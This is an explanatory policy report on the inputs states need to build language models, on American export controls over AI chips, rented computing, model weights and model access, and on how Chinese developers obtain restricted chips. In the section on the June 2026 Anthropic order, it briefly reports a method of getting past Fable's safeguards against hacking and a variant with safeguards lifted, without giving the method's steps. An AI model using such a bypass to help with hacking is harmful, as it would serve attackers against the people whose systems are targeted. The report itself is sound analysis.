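# How export controls and leaked model weights affect the language models governments can build

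## What does a state need to build a language model?

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. After training on trillions of words, and then on worked examples, it can answer questions, translate, summarise documents, write software and, when linked to other programs, carry out tasks on its own. Governments want these abilities for intelligence work, military staff work, cyber operations and public services. Few governments control everything needed to build a language model. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips, mostly to American designs, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022.

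Training a language model produces a file of numbers called weights, or parameters. Small models have a few billion weights and the largest have trillions. Anyone who has the file can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, and these weights are called open. Other developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's computer send a question and receive an answer. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 45 were released through an API. Weights are leaked if they spread publicly without the developer's consent, and stolen if an intruder or insider secretly takes them and keeps them private.

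Many government models start from someone else's weights, and many governments simply buy a commercial model. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index updated in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists about 63 government-backed model projects. Of these, 25 name the existing model they adapted, 21 trained one from scratch, and the rest disclose no base model. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View*, a CNAS commentary from the same month, puts the from-scratch share at about 40 per cent rather than about a third, presumably because it uses a different denominator. The index covers only projects with substantial public investment in domestic computing power, models or data, so it excludes ordinary purchases of a foreign service.

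### Four kinds of state programme

Switzerland trains its own language model, Apertus. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre CSCS lead the work. The first version came out in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team published the weights, data, code and training recipe, which makes Apertus the best-documented case of a state building a language model from start to finish.

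The South Korean government partly funds A.X K1, a model with 519 billion weights, through a science ministry programme. SK Telecom, a telephone company, leads the consortium that built it. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (SK Telecom, 2026) lists reducing reliance on foreign proprietary models as an aim. According to CNAS, the government gave grants of undisclosed size and SK Telecom procured the chips itself. A successor with 688 billion weights followed in August 2026 as part of the same national effort, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

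Ukraine chose to adapt Gemma, Google's open-weight model, to build its national language model, according to a Ukrainian account published by the Tony Blair Institute.

The United States and Australia buy language models from OpenAI. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites American contracts for use in the Defense Department and a 12-month Australian agreement. It adds that governments disclose purchases less often than building projects, so the public record probably understates how many governments buy.

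A country can do several of these at once, and most larger countries do. A ministry might buy a commercial service for routine letters and keep an adapted model on its own machines for files that cannot leave the building.

### Data

Training a language model requires text, which developers count in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes and predicts. The first Apertus models were trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and A.X K1 on about 10 trillion. Stanford HAI estimates that leading models are trained on tens of trillions.

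Most training data comes from the public web, so a foreign government would struggle to withhold it. The work is in preparing the data, which means removing duplicates, junk and personal details, and choosing how much code, mathematics and foreign-language text to include. A state without the staff for this can copy the work of others, such as the Swiss team, which released its data preparation code and a list of every dataset. Careful selection can also partly substitute for scale. Stanford HAI points to Olmo 3.1 Think, which has 32 billion weights, nearly 90 times fewer than Grok 4, and matches it on several benchmarks.

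Model-generated text is a weaker substitute for human text. Stanford HAI reports that mixing the two can speed up pretraining five- to tenfold at scale, but finds no firm evidence that generated text can replace human text in large general models. Small languages are a harder case because the web has too little text in them. A government may itself hold the best supply of text in such a language. Ukraine, for example, is assembling court documents, educational material and wartime archives as public datasets.

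### Chips and power

Engineers measure the arithmetic in a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as one multiplication or one addition. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. *RedWhale* (2024), a paper on adapting a model to Korean, gives the peak speed of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip as 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 10^15.

American export rules use a related measure called total processing performance, or TPP. It multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. For the H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 16,000. Multiplying by the number of bits keeps the score about the same at 8 bits as at 16, because a chip runs roughly twice as fast on numbers half as long. TPP does not measure how quickly the chip reads its memory or exchanges data with other chips, and both matter a good deal when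 thousands of chips work on one model.

An Nvidia H100 chip cost about $34,000 at release, and a current AI chip draws around 1,000 watts. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 such chips would cost three to five billion dollars and need 130 to 180 megawatts from the grid, with the power and cooling taking years to obtain.

A state that cannot buy the best chips can use more of the older or slower ones and pay for the extra electricity, buy domestic chips if there are any, rent machines abroad, or smuggle chips in. It may also already own a suitable computer, though few governments have one available that is comparable to Alps, the public scientific supercomputer used to train Apertus. Alps has 10,752 Nvidia chips and, according to *Apertus* (2025), the report on the model's first version, ranks among the ten most powerful supercomputers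 in the world.

### Pretraining

In pretraining the program reads the text, guesses each next token, and adjusts its weights slightly to make the right guess more likely the next time. It does this trillions of times. Most of the chip-hours go here, and this simple formula gives the length of the run:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips deliver. They lose the rest waiting for data from memory and from each other.

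A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 145 days on 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40 per cent utilisation. The cluster would deliver 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so the run would take 10^26 / (8 × 10^18) = 12.5 million seconds.

The 40 per cent is the least certain number in the calculation. *RedWhale* assumes it for H100s, but *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 per cent for the H800, which has the same peak speed but slower memory and links between chips. The run takes 165 days at 35 per cent and 386 days at 15 per cent, although the chips' TPP is the same in both cases.

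A state short of chips can train for longer on a small cluster, but only up to a point. Chips and algorithms improve during the run, so beyond some length a developer does better to wait and start later with better ones. Epoch AI has used this reasoning to estimate the longest run worth doing.

The total FLOP needed to train a model depends on its size and the amount of text. A common rule of thumb, for a model that uses all its weights on every token, is six operations per weight per token. Training the 70-billion-weight Apertus on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Lu and colleagues report that the run took roughly 6 million chip-hours on 4,096 chips. This implies that the chips ran at about 30 per cent of their peak speed, so the estimate is reasonably consistent with the published figures.

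Efficient model design can reduce the number of chips a state needs. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its weights for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time, in 2.8 million chip-hours, partly by using 8-bit numbers to save chip time. Meta used about 7 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.3, a conventional model a tenth of the size. A.X K1 is also a mixture-of-experts model, with 33 billion of its 519 billion weights active for each token. Its pretraining took about 73 days, first on 1,024 chips and later on 1,536.

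The leading companies use far more computing power. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 80 times the Apertus figure. Training it on the 20,000 chips of the worked case would take almost two years, and finishing in 145 days would require 100,000 chips. Epoch also finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size of their models or datasets, so there may well be larger runs that are not publicly known.

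Estimates now put the cost of a single training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch's data to July 2026 and finds roughly a tenfold rise since GPT-4 in 2023, with wide uncertainty. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. The worked case uses about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost between $104 million and $208 million at the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

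That pays for one successful run, but a developer has to pay for much more. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's $5 billion research computing budget in 2024, and about 23 per cent at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, generated data and unreleased models. A newcomer can avoid some of this spending by learning from others what works. If that saved a lot, followers should spend a clearly larger share of their budgets on final runs than OpenAI does, but only MiniMax does. Three companies are too few to show how large the saving is.

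Hardware failures also raise the cost of training. During 54 days of pretraining Llama 3, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, more than half of them caused by the chips or their memory. A team without experienced engineers will lose more time than Meta did.

A state can skip pretraining by starting from weights that someone else has pretrained. Singapore's national programme adapted a 70-billion-weight Llama model with about 76,000 chip-hours, compared with 6 million for Apertus. No other stage of the pipeline offers as large a saving in compute, which largely explains why so many governments adapt existing models.

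### Post-training

A pretrained model continues text fluently but needs post-training to become a good assistant. The Swiss team's sequence is typical. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to sample requests. In reinforcement learning, it is rewarded for correct results on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. In preference training, it is given pairs of answers and trained to favour the better one. As a last step, the team trained the smaller model towards a published charter of values.

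Post-training needs less computing power than pretraining but much more judgement. MiniMax spent about $530,000 on reinforcement learning for its M1 model, using 512 chips for three weeks. Good examples are the scarce input. Singapore's adapted Llama used 12.3 million instruction pairs in English and 4.5 million in South-East Asian languages. Few ministries could write such a set themselves, but they can download a published one, such as the Swiss mixture, or train on answers written by a stronger foreign model, which is called distillation.

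The stage can change a model a lot. Xu and colleagues report that the 8-billion-weight Apertus scores up to 20 points higher in mathematics with an optional thinking mode, in which it works through a problem before answering.

### Testing

Testing a language model takes few chips but many specialists. Public benchmarks are free, but they mostly measure what their authors cared about, usually in English. Lu and colleagues, several of whom worked on the Singaporean and Swiss programmes, report that no good tests existed for Lao or Khmer, so the Singapore team had to write its own. A defence ministry also lacks good tests for its staff papers, and it cannot ask outsiders to mark the answers.

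Testers also check whether a model could help someone cause harm. Before releasing Apertus 1.5, the Swiss team tested it by hand for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, insurgency, influence campaigns and hacking. A state needs to test a model it has downloaded or bought just as much, because it did not see the training. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national capacity for testing models, including the people who can adapt and run them, costs tens of millions of dollars a year.

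### Inference

Inference, which is running the finished model to get answers, requires chips for as long as the service lasts, and a large model needs many chips just to hold its weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026 and announced as open-weight, has 2.8 trillion weights. A chip of the kind that trained A.X K1 holds about 140 billion bytes, so at one byte per weight, a single copy of Kimi K3 needs about 20 chips. The 70-billion-weight Apertus fits on one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that serving such models to a state's own ministries and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

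Paying for an API avoids all of this, but the text of every query leaves the government's network. Some vendors will solve that problem by installing a dedicated copy inside a government-approved cloud, though the government still depends on the vendor. The risk of that dependence became clear in June 2026, when an American order required licences for foreign access to two Anthropic models. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. The more widely used one came back for foreign customers on 1 July.

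### What each input is worth

Every stage above needs skilled people, who are hard to replace. The Apertus 1.5 report lists a core team of 23 and more than 90 other contributors. Lu and colleagues warn that losing a single lead architect can set a frontier project back by months or years.

| Input | What it lets a state skip | What it does not let a state skip |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Renting machines abroad; buying answers from a foreign provider | Data, experiments, and engineers who can keep a long run going |
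| Weights | Pretraining, with its data and most of its chip-hours | Chips for inference; post-training for local languages and tasks; testing for flaws the developer left in |
| API access | The entire pipeline, hardware included | Trust in the provider, which sees the queries and can cut off the service |
| Data | Collection and cleaning; part of the dependence on foreign examples | Chips and everything after them |
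| Skilled people | Some failed experiments, and some chip-hours through better design | The chips themselves |

Of the five, computing power is the easiest for a government to target if it wants to deny a rival a model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons. Large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Sellers can refuse to supply advanced chips. And regulators can count FLOP, as the European Union does when it puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 (Apertus falls just below that line, and the worked case is ten times above it). Ownership is also concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) placed about 75 per cent of the AI supercomputing performance in its dataset in the United States and 15 per cent in China, as of early 2025. Ansari's reasons apply best before a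 chip is sold, because afterwards the seller cannot reliably check where it went or what it is computing.

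## What do American export controls restrict?

The United States has required a licence for exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Since 19 November 2026 it has also required one for chips that will supply large amounts of rented computing power to Chinese companies from data centres abroad. Model weights, and access to models through an API, are mostly free of such controls today. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the system, had a rule on weights for 22 months and never enforced it. Its control on access to two Anthropic models lasted 18 days in June 2026. (Iran, North Korea and Cuba are under much wider American embargoes, which cover far more than AI.)

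### How a licence requirement works

BIS controls exports through the Export Administration Regulations, or EAR. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes these rules and lets the government regulate exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The Act also exempts BIS from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and take comments first, so a control can take effect the day BIS publishes it.

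An exporter first checks whether the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to the item. They cover American goods and many goods that foreign factories make with American technology, including the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. A covered foreign-made chip stays covered after it is built into a foreign server, according to a summary in the National Law Review (2026).

An item's classification number and destination together determine whether the exporter must apply for a licence. The number is 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. BIS reviews applications under a published policy. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case review", BIS weighs each application without a stated leaning.

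Controls by destination are easy to get round, because a buyer in a permitted country can use the chips on somebody else's behalf. End-use controls therefore depend on what the buyer will do with the item. A sale that would not otherwise need a licence needs one if the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden use, which includes awareness that such a use is highly probable. BIS can also tell a single company by letter that certain sales need a licence. Lawyers call this an is-informed letter, and the Anthropic order of June 2026 was one.

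Since October 2023, BIS has also required a licence to supply advanced chips for any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5, the American list of 22 arms-embargoed countries. The rule covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm Katten, lists the D:5 countries, which include China, Iran and North Korea but also Cambodia, Iraq and Nicaragua.

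BIS also keeps lists of named companies, the best known being the Entity List. Restrictions on a listed company used to apply only to that company, not to its legally separate subsidiaries. The Affiliates Rule of 29 September 2025 extended them to any company at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies (Tewarie, 2025, *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications*). BIS suspended the rule for one year that November, after a trade truce between Washington and Beijing. The year ended on 9 November 2026, so anyone relying on the rule would need to check whether BIS extended the suspension.

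### Chips

The original chip rule, issued on 7 October 2022, covered fast AI chips, the computers that contain them, supercomputers, and the equipment for making advanced chips. It was aimed mainly at China and Macau. The rule applied to a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the H800, which exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

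The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) amended the rule a year later and removed the link-speed test, so the H800 needed a licence too. The amendment also covered less powerful chips and more countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. According to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), BIS had seen Chinese buyers obtain restricted items through third countries.

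On 15 January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to export one band of chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would deny them. The band covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Federal Register, 2026). It includes Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 (about 16,000) but better memory, and AMD's MI325X, which is just under the TPP limit at 20,919. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so BIS still presumes denial.

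To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter has to show that:

- the chip is already on sale in the United States, and sales to China will not delay any American order;
- production for China will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American users have received;
- the buyer screens its own customers and keeps unauthorised ones from using the chips remotely;
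- an independent American laboratory will test a sample of each batch in the United States before export.

The application must also list any remote users in, or with a parent company in, Russia, Iran, North Korea, China and four other places.

The cap on shipments is generous. If Nvidia had sold 400,000 H200s to American users, up to 200,000 could go to China, enough for ten clusters like the one in the earlier example of a 10^26 FLOP run.

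The looser policy applies only to direct exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial if a Chinese company wants the same chips for its data centre in Malaysia, or if the chips would reach China from a third country.

The January policy still appears to be in force. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), writes that the existing chip controls continue alongside the November 2026 rule, which did not change the technical thresholds. The January policy doesn't show how many H200s have reached China, because BIS can still refuse any application. BIS expected the change to bring in only about 100 more applications a year.

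The Chip Security Act, still a bill in both houses of Congress in March 2026, would require exported chips to carry security mechanisms, chiefly to confirm their location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' trade body, opposed it that month. In *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the association's president, John Neuffer, called the mechanisms untested and potentially infeasible, and warned that they could undermine trust in American chips abroad.

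### Rented computing

A company that rents time on a chip does not take delivery of it. BIS concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips could apparently rent them in a neighbouring country, and many did.

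The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the change on 15 November in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the current official American term for what earlier rules called artificial intelligence.) The press release describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this unusual wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

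The rule, numbered RIN 0694-AK50, adds section 744.24 to the EAR. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or Group D:5. The TPP of all the chips those companies can use counts towards the total. Data centres that share workloads as a single pool count as one, even if their only connection is digital.

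To show that it lacked knowledge, a supplier must collect the checks that a data centre has made on its customers, including who owns or controls each one. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew.

The licence requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Thailand later begins serving Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, cites a passage in which BIS extends the control to a data centre whose non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. The chip rule could therefore cover an AI service that runs on foreign servers and sells to Chinese clients.

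BIS reviews applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply. Computing used only for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that ranks products in an online shop, is exempt if the supplier reports it, but systems that generate new content do not qualify. Data centres inside the United States are also outside the rule, because nobody has exported their chips. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) points out that the rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents computing from an American facility.

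A data centre that was already serving such companies above the threshold has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue.

#### What 12 million TPP can train

The threshold equals 758 H100s, or 334 of the newer B200s. Dividing the threshold by 16 bits gives the cluster's speed on 16-bit numbers, whatever the chips: 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, FLOP per second. At 40 per cent utilisation the cluster delivers 3 × 10^17, and the formula gives

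10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) = 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about ten and a half years.

At full speed the run would take a little over four years, and it would take more than ten only if utilisation fell below about 42 per cent. Doing all the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers would roughly halve these times. Even so, nobody could train a leading 2026 model in a useful time on a cluster this size.

Training DeepSeek-V3, a smaller model, took 2.8 million chip-hours on chips with the H100's peak speed, which 757 such chips could supply in about five months. A Chinese company could rent that many abroad without triggering section 744.24, as long as the data centre's other restricted customers did not push the total over the section's threshold. The company would probably also have to use no more than half of the centre's computing. BIS now reads its 2023 headquarters control as covering chips exported to a data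 centre if a Chinese company is the main remote user, meaning that it uses more than 50 per cent of the computing.

A company could also rent slightly less than the threshold in each of several unconnected data centres. This would not help much with a single large training run, where the chips must constantly exchange data, but it would work well enough for experiments and inference. Lawyers mostly agree that the threshold is strict. WilmerHale calls it notably low because a 2025 rule would have let a single customer receive more than twice as much without a licence. But it still leaves a government considerable room to build a competent mid-sized model.

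#### Countries and foundries

Besides the control on data centres, the November rule requires a licence for any advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher in these countries. Recipients with an American head office or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight adds the United Arab Emirates to the list, with an exception for pre-approved buyers. Other law firms do not count the Emirates as a new addition, perhaps because the 2023 rule already covered them.

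The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. BIS presumes an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless the factory can show otherwise, and the rule removes some ways to do so when the designer is from China or certain other countries. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers, who cannot obtain "authorised" status and need individual approval.

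### Weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security tried once to control model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last week of the Biden administration, created classification number 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. The classification did not cover open weights.

BIS also used the weights rule to cover rented computing. An export lawyer writes in Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) that the rule presumed certain cloud services for Chinese developers would end in an unauthorised export of 4E091 weights. BIS probably reasoned that a company that trains a large model on rented machines abroad will want to take the weights home.

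Chip companies and allied governments protested the rule, which also sorted countries into tiers for chip purchases. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule deleted 4E091 along with the tiers. Model weights no longer have their own classification number.

With few exceptions, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not apply to published material, including open model weights. Section 734.7 treats information and software as published once anyone can obtain them with no restriction on passing them on, and posting them on a public website is enough. Controls on open weights would also be hard to enforce, because an order to the developer does not remove the copies that thousands of people have already downloaded. Many of the strongest open weights come from Chinese companies, which do not need American permission to publish them.

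However, the same section controls computer files for making a gun frame even after someone has posted them online. BIS could in principle write a similar rule for weights. The rule would do little about weights already in circulation, but it might deter American developers from publishing new ones.

Closed weights are legally easier to control because the developer has not released the file. Lawyers at Mayer Brown (Mondaq, 2026) suggest that BIS could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category for items that have no classification yet. They are discussing AI models in general, but weights would be a natural candidate. BIS may also send a letter requiring a licence for any item subject to the EAR if it sees an unacceptable risk that the item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

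### Access to models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the licensing system to the use of a model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer its Fable and Mythos models, including to any foreign person anywhere. American rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export", so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

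Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse, such as hacking, and was on general sale, while Mythos has some of those safeguards lifted and was available only to a limited group. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

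The government was concerned about a method of getting past Fable's safeguards, which a US company had reportedly brought to senior officials. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the method was used to find a few minor, already known software flaws, and it argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, and the government has not published its evidence.

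When Anthropic shut down both models, foreign governments lost access along with everyone else. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign staff, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable. American organisations that run critical infrastructure could then use Mythos again.

On the same day, another developer, which Mayer Brown does not name, released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. It did so voluntarily, without a licensing letter. An executive order of 2 June had set up a process for this kind of cooperation.

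Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), he wrote that a licence was no longer needed, even for deemed exports. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security problems, among other things. Fable became available again worldwide on 1 July, Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. The withdrawal did not settle whether the department had the power to impose the controls.

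### Does BIS have the authority?

The letter to Anthropic and the rule on rented computing both treat remote use as something BIS has the authority to license. Export lawyers have several objections to this, which are stronger against the letter than against the rule.

A customer who queries a model receives answers but no part of the model. Mayer Brown counts three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that found remote use of software was not an export as long as the user received no source code or technology. All three are still on BIS's website.

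Another question is what the letter controlled. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify any such item for Fable or Mythos. The letter also required a licence for every foreigner, relying partly on a provision about military intelligence services that is tied to particular countries. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. The letter's other legal ground was a power in the 2018 Act to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, which is broader and probably the government's better argument.

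Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the letter struck down, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory powers. Because Lutnick has since withdrawn the controls, the court may well find that there is nothing left to decide.

The rule on rented computing has a firmer legal basis, because the licence applies to chips that BIS has controlled for years. The EAR already count a change in an item's end use within a country as a transfer, so BIS can argue that a data centre changes the use of its chips when it takes on a large Chinese customer. But WilmerHale says the rule appears to expand BIS's authority, since it in effect regulates a service that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies.

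The 90-day deadline is the weakest part. A data centre that lawfully imported its chips and was already serving Chinese customers before November has not exported or transferred anything since. WilmerHale observes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the required licence would lift. The penalty for continuing without one is to "face future export restrictions", as quoted by the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS's main leverage over these operators is probably that they will want to buy more American chips.

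BIS also says that the 2023 headquarters control has always covered chips exported for a data centre whose main remote user is Chinese, and it invites companies that broke the rule on this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls its assertions about past deployments contestable. In October 2023, BIS wrote that it was concerned about China's use of rented computing and was still considering how to respond, which the lawyer on Mondaq takes as an admission that the rules did not then cover it. BIS's current position does not flatly contradict that statement, since it covers only cases in which a Chinese company uses more than half of the capacity. But a data centre operator reading the rules in 2024 would have had little reason to expect this interpretation.

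Congress could settle the question for the future by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the 2018 Act so that BIS could control remote access to items under the EAR. BIS had argued for the bill. WilmerHale and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks the power now, though legislators sometimes write bills to confirm a power that an agency already has. The House passed it by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). It had not become law by 18 November, and it will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

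## How do Chinese developers get restricted computing power?

Chinese AI companies access American-designed chips by buying them under licence, renting them abroad and buying smuggled ones. In at least one case, a Chinese company also had a foreign factory make restricted chips under false pretences. Chinese AI companies also use chips designed in China. The evidence is uneven. Nvidia's accounts record licensed sales and indictments describe smuggling, but much of what is known about rental comes from press reports with unnamed sources. Only one defendant in the smuggling cases described here has pleaded guilty.

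### Licensed purchases

In January 2026 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Beijing had allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), an April report by the US House Select Committee on China, cites reports that more than 400,000 of these chips could reach China's leading AI firms.

Far fewer H200s reached China. David Feith, a former National Security Council official who favours stricter controls, said that none had arrived as of April (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, 2026). The first deliveries came in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that Washington had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Reuters' unnamed sources, cited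 in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, said that by November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval.

Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). If each had received 10,000 chips, the total would have been 100,000, a quarter of the number reported in January.

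The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips to China from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. At the H100's launch price of about $34,000, that would buy roughly 70,000 chips, whereas 600,000 would cost about $20 billion. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of the stockpile, or Nvidia may have booked the sales in other countries. The sources may also be wrong.

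For most of 2026, Beijing held back H200s that Washington was willing to license because it wants Chinese firms to depend less on American technology. Officials reportedly told firms to use domestic chips for inference and keep H200s for training. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

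Weaker chips remain legal to sell. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which fall below the control thresholds, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

### Rented capacity abroad

The largest single rental deal on record is ByteDance's in Malaysia. The House Select Committee on China describes a press report that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was using a company called Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips there. The build-out was worth more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times the value of Aolani's hardware before the deal. The committee mentions no charge against either company.

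Measured by TPP, 36,000 B200s equal about 81,000 H100s, or more than 100 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule on rented computing. At 40 per cent utilisation, they could finish the 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example in about 36 days, and a run the size of Grok 4's in about six months. ByteDance was presumably the main user, so under BIS's current, contested reading of its 2023 rule, the chips would have needed a licence even before November.

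Some Chinese companies may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300, outright abroad. Feith argues that this became possible by accident. The Biden administration had made the 2023 control on overseas subsidiaries part of its January 2025 diffusion rule, and the Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025 without replacing it. BIS said on 31 May 2026 that such sales need a licence. Feith says Chinese firms had apparently been using the gap for months by then.

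Other companies also depend on foreign data centres. Alibaba reportedly trained recent Qwen models in South-East Asia. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, says Alibaba and Moonshot rely on foreign data centres more than other developers do. In July 2026 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026), but no court has tested the allegation.

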